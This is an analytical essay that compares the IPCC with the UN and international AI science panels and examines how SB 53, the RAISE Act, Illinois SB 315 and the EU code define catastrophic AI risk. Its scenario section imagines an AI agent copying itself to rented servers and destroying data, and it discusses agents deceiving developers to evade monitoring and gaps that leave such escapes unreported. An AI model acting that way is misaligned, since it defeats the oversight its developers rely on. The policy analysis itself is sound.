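Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It does no research of its own. Three groups of scientists review what others have published on the physical science, on the effects of warming, and on ways to cut emissions. Each group writes a long report and a short summary for policymakers. As the IPCC (2024) explains in its factsheets, governments take part at several stages:

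1. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it.
2. They revise the draft and add a summary. Experts and governments comment on both at the same time.
3. The authors prepare final versions, and governments send written comments on the summary.
4. Government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary line by line until everyone agrees.
5. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without editing individual lines.

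IPCC authors decide whether a government's proposed change is scientifically correct, according to Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy*. This stops governments from adding false sentences to the summary, but not from blocking true ones. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Finland wanted the 2023 summary to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, but the line was left out after Saudi Arabia objected. In return for such omissions, the scientists get a text that governments can hardly dismiss later, because those governments agreed to every line.

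A full cycle takes five to seven years, according to Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, and the process can stall. Governments failed at six meetings in a row to agree when to publish the next three reports, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Many countries want all three in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal in asking for at least some of them later, Carbon Brief reports. On 4 December 2026 governments agreed a budget for 2027, which kept the work going, but put off the timetable until March. Governments probably fight this hard over the date because the reports have some influence.

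### Two panels for AI

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, who later helped to devise MAIM, published *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, which called for an independent body to tell governments what AI can do and what is coming. Two weeks later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the British government commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says the panel grew out of a recommendation from the Secretary-General's advisers on AI.

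| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau of scientists selects them | An independent chair leads the writers; over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints 40 members for three years |
| Who approves the text | 195 governments, line by line for the summary | The writers; the advisers give technical feedback only | The members, by "broad consensus" |
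| How often it reports | Every five to seven years, with special reports in between | Every year, with shorter updates | Every year, with briefs on particular subjects |
| Subject | Climate science, effects and responses | Since 2026, risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, except military uses |
| Position in December 2026 | Six assessments complete; no timetable for the seventh | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | Preliminary report in July 2026; first full report due in 2027 |

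The climate panel clearly influenced the design of the UN's AI panel. The IPCC describes its assessments as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) uses the same phrase for its own work. But governments don't approve any part of either AI report. Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN to copy the IPCC by writing its report with governments over several years, and to leave a faster annual report on advanced AI to independent scientists elsewhere. The UN instead chose something close to a process led purely by scientists, which they had warned might dilute the discussion of risk without gaining the political support that the UN is good at winning.

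The choice had the advantage of speed. The UN panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, while the IPCC has spent longer than that arguing about its calendar. The panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that the gap between AI's abilities and the management of its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. At the launch, António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). However, governments were not asked to agree to the findings, so they can still say that they didn't.

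US agreement would matter most, since the country has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. The United States voted against appointing the UN panel in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Two American scientists sit on the panel as individuals. The safety report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated advisers. In 2025 the United States also missed an IPCC meeting for the first time, as Carbon Brief noted.

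The two AI reports are also less independent than their separate origins suggest. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the safety report repeatedly, so a danger described in both shouldn't count as confirmed twice. The division of labour is still sensible. The 2025 safety report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition partly to complement the UN's work.

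Separating scientific assessment from rule-making is older than the IPCC. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the UN's committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955. That committee evaluates the effects of radiation and leaves safety standards to bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also has steady funding from the UN's regular budget, whereas the IPCC relies partly on voluntary contributions and nearly ran out of money. The AI panel may face the same trouble, since its secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation for support the panel could not have done its job without.

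### From Bletchley to Delhi

Governments have held four AI summits so far, and their names roughly reflect how their purpose changed. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in November 2023 concentrated on misuse, control and cybersecurity in frontier AI. In Seoul the following May, the hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, and 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment and public benefits. Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. India held the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 safety report that for India and the global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential.

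This was partly a retreat from safety. But Pouget and colleagues had predicted in 2024 that a narrow focus on advanced AI would frustrate countries more worried about missing out on the technology. The UN panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. Climate talks widened similarly as poorer countries pressed for money and for help with damage they had done little to cause.

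Those talks, however, take place under the 1992 climate convention, a treaty with a stated objective that a host can't replace with a new theme. AI summits have no treaty, so each host could redefine the subject. The UN panel calls these summits and similar forums "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and says governments need something more sustained. The summits have still had some effect on companies. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, although most such measures remain voluntary.

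### Measurements, mechanisms and emitters

Climate scientists measure carbon dioxide and temperature in ways that anyone can check, and both change slowly. The world warms by perhaps 0.15°C during a six-year IPCC cycle, so a report is still broadly right when the next one appears. The UN panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows three- to eightfold in a year. Even at the slower pace, it would grow more than a thousandfold in six years if the trend lasted that long.

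Test scores also change quickly. According to the panel's July report, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be very hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. Reports should therefore come out at least once a year, and both AI bodies were right to plan shorter updates. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* describes one from November 2025, less than three months before the full edition.

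AI companies also hold much of the best evidence. The IPCC can rely mainly on peer-reviewed research, but AI developers design many of the safety tests for their own models and choose which results to share. A panel that reads only published papers will get late and selective information about the most advanced systems. It needs some right to see unpublished results, or at least help from testers who can see them.

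Experts also agree less about how AI could cause harm than about how climate change does. Climate scientists agree that carbon dioxide traps heat and argue mostly about how much warming follows, how fast and where, while AI researchers disagree about whether a system could escape human control at all. They also have far more possible harms to sort through. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) mentions a database of some 1,600 AI risks. If a panel publishes only what all its members accept, the disputed dangers, including the worst ones, will shrink to a few bland sentences.

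The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed supermajority voting instead of the IPCC's full consensus. That would stop one member from blocking a sentence, but a vote can't show that the minority is wrong. It would be more useful to publish both views, with the evidence that would change each side's mind. The UN panel's mandate allows this because it calls for documenting disagreements as well as consensus.

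The sources of the harm differ too. Greenhouse gases come from billions of cars, boilers and cows, so climate policy has to change what ordinary people do in nearly every country. A handful of firms develop frontier AI. By the UN panel's figures, institutions in the United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, and private companies produced 91 per cent of the worldwide total. In principle, a few governments could regulate these firms without waiting for 195 countries to agree. A panel with members from every region gains legitimacy, but it can't make up for the absence of the governments with power over the developers.

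Far more people use AI than develop it. Over a billion people use chatbots every week, and anyone can adapt a model whose weights are public. Mass use can cause harms such as a gradual loss of trust in what people read. These harms resemble greenhouse gas emissions more closely than a single company's decision to train a dangerous model does.

### Does AI have tipping points?

In climate science, a tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change reinforces itself. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air, so it melts faster. Researchers disagree about where the threshold lies, but they can express it as a temperature and test their estimates against models and past climates.

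Good's intelligence explosion follows the same pattern, since each improvement makes the next one easier. He proposed it in 1965, decades before climate scientists made the term popular, so he didn't borrow the idea from them. Kasirzadeh more clearly borrows from climate science in comparing accumulative AI risk to greenhouse gases. The UN panel writes that "we are at an inflection point", but gives no threshold and seems to mean only that this is an important moment. The phrase would be more informative with a measurement, such as how much AI research AI systems can do without human help.

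### A better guide than nuclear weapons?

Companies sell AI to people who want it, much as they sell petrol, and a lot of the damage is an unintended by-product that can build up for years before anyone notices. Climate policy is the better guide to harms of this kind because it tries to change a profitable industry while people go on using its products. Nuclear policy is mainly about keeping a weapon away from those who don't have it, which is little help with lost jobs or chatbots that harm their users' mental health. Afina and Lewis therefore had good reason to prefer a scientific panel to nuclear-style inspectors.

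The record of climate panels and summits isn't encouraging. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than they were then. Governments took 27 years from the founding of the panel to reach the Paris Agreement, under which they revise their pledges every five years. Warming builds up gradually, so they had time to learn, though the delay did considerable harm. If an AI system escaped human control, governments might not get another chance to correct their mistakes.

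Using climate change as a model may also suggest that scientists must agree before governments can act. Pouget and colleagues call shared scientific understanding a "necessary precondition" for progress on climate, biodiversity and radiation. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that industrial chemicals caused the hole over Antarctica.

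Both AI panels recognise the problem and call it the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may get stuck with measures that don't work, but if they wait for proof, it may come too late. One way around this is to decide on the response in advance. Vaishnaw's foreword mentions "if-then" commitments, like Anthropic's, in which a dangerous ability triggers precautions. Governments could agree on similar triggers and ask a panel to report when AI has reached one. The panel could do this without prescribing any policy, and nobody would need to approve its findings line by line.

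## How laws define catastrophic AI risk

A law on catastrophic AI risk has to define the term so that companies facing fines know which events count, though a scientific panel can leave it undefined. On 29 September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the first American law on frontier AI safety. New York and Illinois have since adopted SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The European Union started from product safety but arrived at a similar list of dangers.

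### One definition in three states

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

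- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or, if a human had done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 federal reporting rule. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

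The table compares this law with three other texts. The New York text is the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act. The Illinois text is SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European text is the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

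| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Published 10 July 2025; the legal duties behind it began on 2 August 2025 |
| Size of harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same | No number |
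| Routes to harm | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks or crimes without human oversight; escape from control | Same | Same | CBRN; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; any other systemic risk the developer finds |
| Main duties of large developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; summarise risk assessments for each new model; send the state summaries on internal use | Same, and file a statement of owners and contacts | Same as New York, and hire an independent auditor every year | Assess each risk before release and reduce it until it is acceptable; usually bring in outside evaluators |
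| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger.

None of the state laws sets a safety standard. Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, publish them in a framework, and risk a fine of up to $1 million if they don't follow it (up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois). California's legislators noted that the major developers had already written such frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic's policy, with its AI Safety Levels, was one. A developer may loosen its framework, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

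The European code is stricter as written, because a developer must keep reducing a risk until it can call the risk acceptable, though it still writes its own criteria for that. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Enforcement starts in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones, according to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

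### Fifty deaths or ten million

In 2008 Bostrom and Cirkovic gave one example of an event that clearly counted as a global catastrophe and one that clearly didn't. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk is far below both.

| Yardstick | Deaths | Damage | Multiple of SB 53's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as a global catastrophe (2008) | 10 million | $10 trillion | 200,000 for deaths, 10,000 for money |
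| Too small to count (2008) | 10,000 | $10 billion | 200 for deaths, 10 for money |
| Anthropic's first scaling policy (2023) | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Dozens or more for deaths, hundreds for money |
| SB 53 (2025) | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion | 1 |

An event could therefore kill 200 times as many people as California's law requires and still be too small to meet the researchers' definition. The gap in deaths is even wider because people who are seriously injured count towards California's threshold of 50. The law also omits the word "global", so a disaster in a single building could qualify.

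The gap between the two definitions is smaller for money than for deaths because they use different ratios of damage to deaths. The 2008 figures work out at $1 million of damage per death, and SB 53's at $20 million. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at over $13 million, so California's ratio looks closer to the values used in ordinary American regulation than to those in research on the end of civilisation.

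A low threshold makes sense because a duty to report a disaster only after ten million deaths would help nobody, and a model that has helped to kill 60 people may be able to help kill many more. The lower threshold covers any global catastrophe caused through one of the listed routes, but almost all the events it covers would fall short of one. If a developer reported a 1 per cent chance of a "catastrophic" incident under SB 53, that would be alarming, but the figure would give almost no information about the chance of losing a tenth of humanity. These company assessments therefore aren't comparable with forecasts like Ord's.

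It is also unclear how much of the legal term came from the academic one. SB 53's vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, and the first version of the RAISE Act regulated "critical harm". SB 53 changed the phrase to "catastrophic risk", which AI companies were already using in their own policies. American insurers also use the word "catastrophe", for events that cause at least $25 million in insured losses. The federal act of 2022, by contrast, used the researchers' full phrase, including the word "global".

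### A biological attack

Suppose a chatbot gives a small group expert-level help with a pathogen, and the group releases it, killing 200 people. All three state definitions cover this, provided the model materially contributed and the group couldn't have found much the same information elsewhere. Investigators would probably need the group's conversations with the model to prove either condition. The European code would cover the attack even if it killed only one person.

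Suppose the group makes three separate releases that kill 40 people each. The total is 120, but no single incident passes the enacted law's threshold of 50, so lawyers would have to argue that the three releases were one incident. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 set a higher threshold, more than 100 people, but would have covered this case because it counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

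Changing the weapon in the example shows the effect of grouping AI with weapons of mass destruction. If the chatbot gives the same expert help with a truck bomb, and the bomb kills 200 people, the state definitions don't cover it, because a conventional bomb isn't a CBRN weapon, the bombers were in charge throughout, and the model never escaped anyone's control. The drafters most likely took over an existing list of weapons that people associate with mass death. Difficulty proving causation can't explain the difference, since the conversations would be equally good evidence in both cases. The easy availability of bomb-making instructions can't explain it either, because the exclusion for public information already deals with that.

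The final law covers fewer cyberattacks than the July draft, which included models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". It covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who directs an AI system step by step could cause $2 billion in damage without meeting the law's definition. The European code covers help with large cyberattacks regardless of who directs them.

### An agent that escapes

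If an AI agent copied itself to rented servers against its developer's wishes and destroyed $300 million worth of company data without hurting anyone, the incident would not meet the definition. Escape from control is one of the listed routes, but the damage would be less than a third of the required $1 billion.

The developer might still have to report a "critical safety incident", a separate category with its own tests. The theft or escape of a model's weights, or loss of control of the model, counts only if someone dies or is injured. Otherwise, the agent must have deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that used a gap in the controls without deceiving its developer or hurting anyone might never appear in a report.

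In July the draft had counted any unauthorised removal of a model's weights, and any loss of control that damaged property. By September the legislators had limited some kinds of incident to those that actually caused harm. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The gap therefore comes from bargaining with industry, and has little to do with nuclear weapons or germs. (The list gives no reason for another change, the drop from 100 people to 50, which made the law broader.)

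Under the European code, the same developer would have five days to report. The code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes a model's removal of its own weights among the serious cybersecurity breaches that trigger this deadline.

The state laws are better at making companies look for this danger than at making them report its early signs, because the $1 billion figure matters less before an incident than after it. A developer has to assess whether its model could cause that much damage, and an agent that can destroy $300 million worth of data might well be able to destroy more.

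### Slow harm to millions of users

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and 100,000 of them would have gone to hospital with a mental health crisis this year anyway. The chatbot adds 5,000 more. Those extra cases are a hundred times the threshold in SB 53, but the state definitions don't cover them, for two separate reasons. The cases don't come from a single incident, and the chatbot didn't help with a weapon, commit a crime or escape human control.

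The single-incident rule has an ordinary legal justification, which is that one explosion or outbreak is much easier to investigate than harm spread across many separate cases. Of the 105,000 people in hospital, about 4.8 per cent are there because of the chatbot, and nobody can tell which ones. If a court asked whether the chatbot "more likely than not" harmed a particular patient, it would have to answer no in every case, unless there was other evidence, such as the patient's conversations.

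But difficulty of proof doesn't explain the list of routes. Legislators could have required developers to study harm across all their users, since statistics can reveal 5,000 extra cases even when no individual case is provable. They instead listed sudden, violent or criminal events, as one would expect if they had weapons and disasters in mind. In Kasirzadeh's terms, the list fits decisive risks and misses most accumulative ones. California addressed some of the slower harms in a separate law on companion chatbots, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53. One statute doesn't have to cover everything, but under SB 53 a company can truthfully report no catastrophic risk while its product harms thousands of people.

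The European code covers part of this case. It names public mental health among the risks that developers should consider, and gives them 15 days to report serious harm to a person's mental health. Its compulsory list includes harmful manipulation of large populations. However, a systemic risk has to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker chatbot might do the same damage. Companies are still working out what the manipulation category means in practice. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the signatories' taskforce spent part of its third meeting on how to identify manipulation scenarios.

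### How the definition reached the statute book

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. One of the outside groups that formally sponsored the bill was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 22-word statement on extinction the year before. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, saying that rules should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing, and asked a group of experts for advice.

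In a draft published in March 2025, these advisers defended acting before there is full proof, arguing that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. Their final report in June emphasised transparency, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this encouraged Wiener to rewrite SB 53 the following month.

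The committee analysis of SB 53 for the July hearing warned that a frontier model could "help cure disease or design the next pandemic", and quoted the International AI Safety Report on the danger of waiting for stronger evidence. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* noted that California would become the first American state to regulate catastrophic risk. The enacted findings cite the advisers' report and testimony at legislative hearings, and name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers.

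This is good evidence that people from the AI safety field helped write the law, but weaker evidence that grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear war shaped it. The idea of weapons as a route to catastrophe could have come directly from the companies' own frameworks, which had included tests for bioweapons since 2023, and it is partly an inference that the older list of global dangers influenced those frameworks.

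It is much clearer how the definition spread from California to New York and Illinois. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's, including a remark in the findings about forecasting wildfires. In Illinois, one bill repeated most of California's findings, and another, the Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, borrowed the title as well. The version that became law in July 2026 follows what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the "same core regulatory template". New York and Illinois therefore took the number 50 from California,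 which is sensible for companies that operate in all three states but adds no support for the number itself.

The states differ more in who receives the reports. California chose its Office of Emergency Services, which also prepares for earthquakes and epidemics, and Illinois chose its emergency management and homeland security agency. Both agencies now deal with AI alongside other disasters, much as federal officials did after the act of 2022. New York instead chose its financial regulator.

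### Starting from product safety

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about products. Under European product law, a manufacturer checks that a toy or a medical device meets requirements before selling it, and watches for problems afterwards. The proposal applied this approach to AI systems based on their use, with strict rules for uses such as hiring. It had no special rules for general-purpose models, but lawmakers added them during negotiations that ended in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared.

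The code of practice still uses the vocabulary of product law. Developers "place" models on the market and carry out "post-market monitoring", and the first aim Samwald and colleagues give is to improve the functioning of the EU's internal market. The AI Act defines even a systemic risk as "having a significant impact on the Union market", whether through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. Read literally, this definition would include a pandemic because of its effect on the market.

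This origin helps explain why the code has no minimum number of deaths. A manufacturer can't defend a toaster that electrocuted one person by pointing out that its other users were unharmed. Risk in product law depends on both how likely a harm is and how severe it is, so one death can matter without being a catastrophe. Product law can also cover slow and widespread harm, which is a familiar problem with medicines and chemicals.

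Yet three of the code's four compulsory risks closely match the American list. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, reports that the drafters "seesawed" on the definition and that early drafts also included infringements of fundamental rights. According to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, by the second draft developers had to consider these infringements only when looking for additional risks. The final code attributes its list partly to "international approaches".

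The drafters are another possible link. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the statement on extinction, chaired one of the working groups. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, works at GovAI, which grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute's AI governance programme. They probably brought the field's priorities to the drafting. But they worked with other experts and took comments from companies and campaigners, and the published code doesn't show who argued for what.

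Product law is weakest where a company uses a model without selling it. The European code requires lighter tests throughout development, but a full assessment only before a model goes on the market. An advanced model could escape its developer's control, or help to build its successor, months before then. The American laws address internal use more directly. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.
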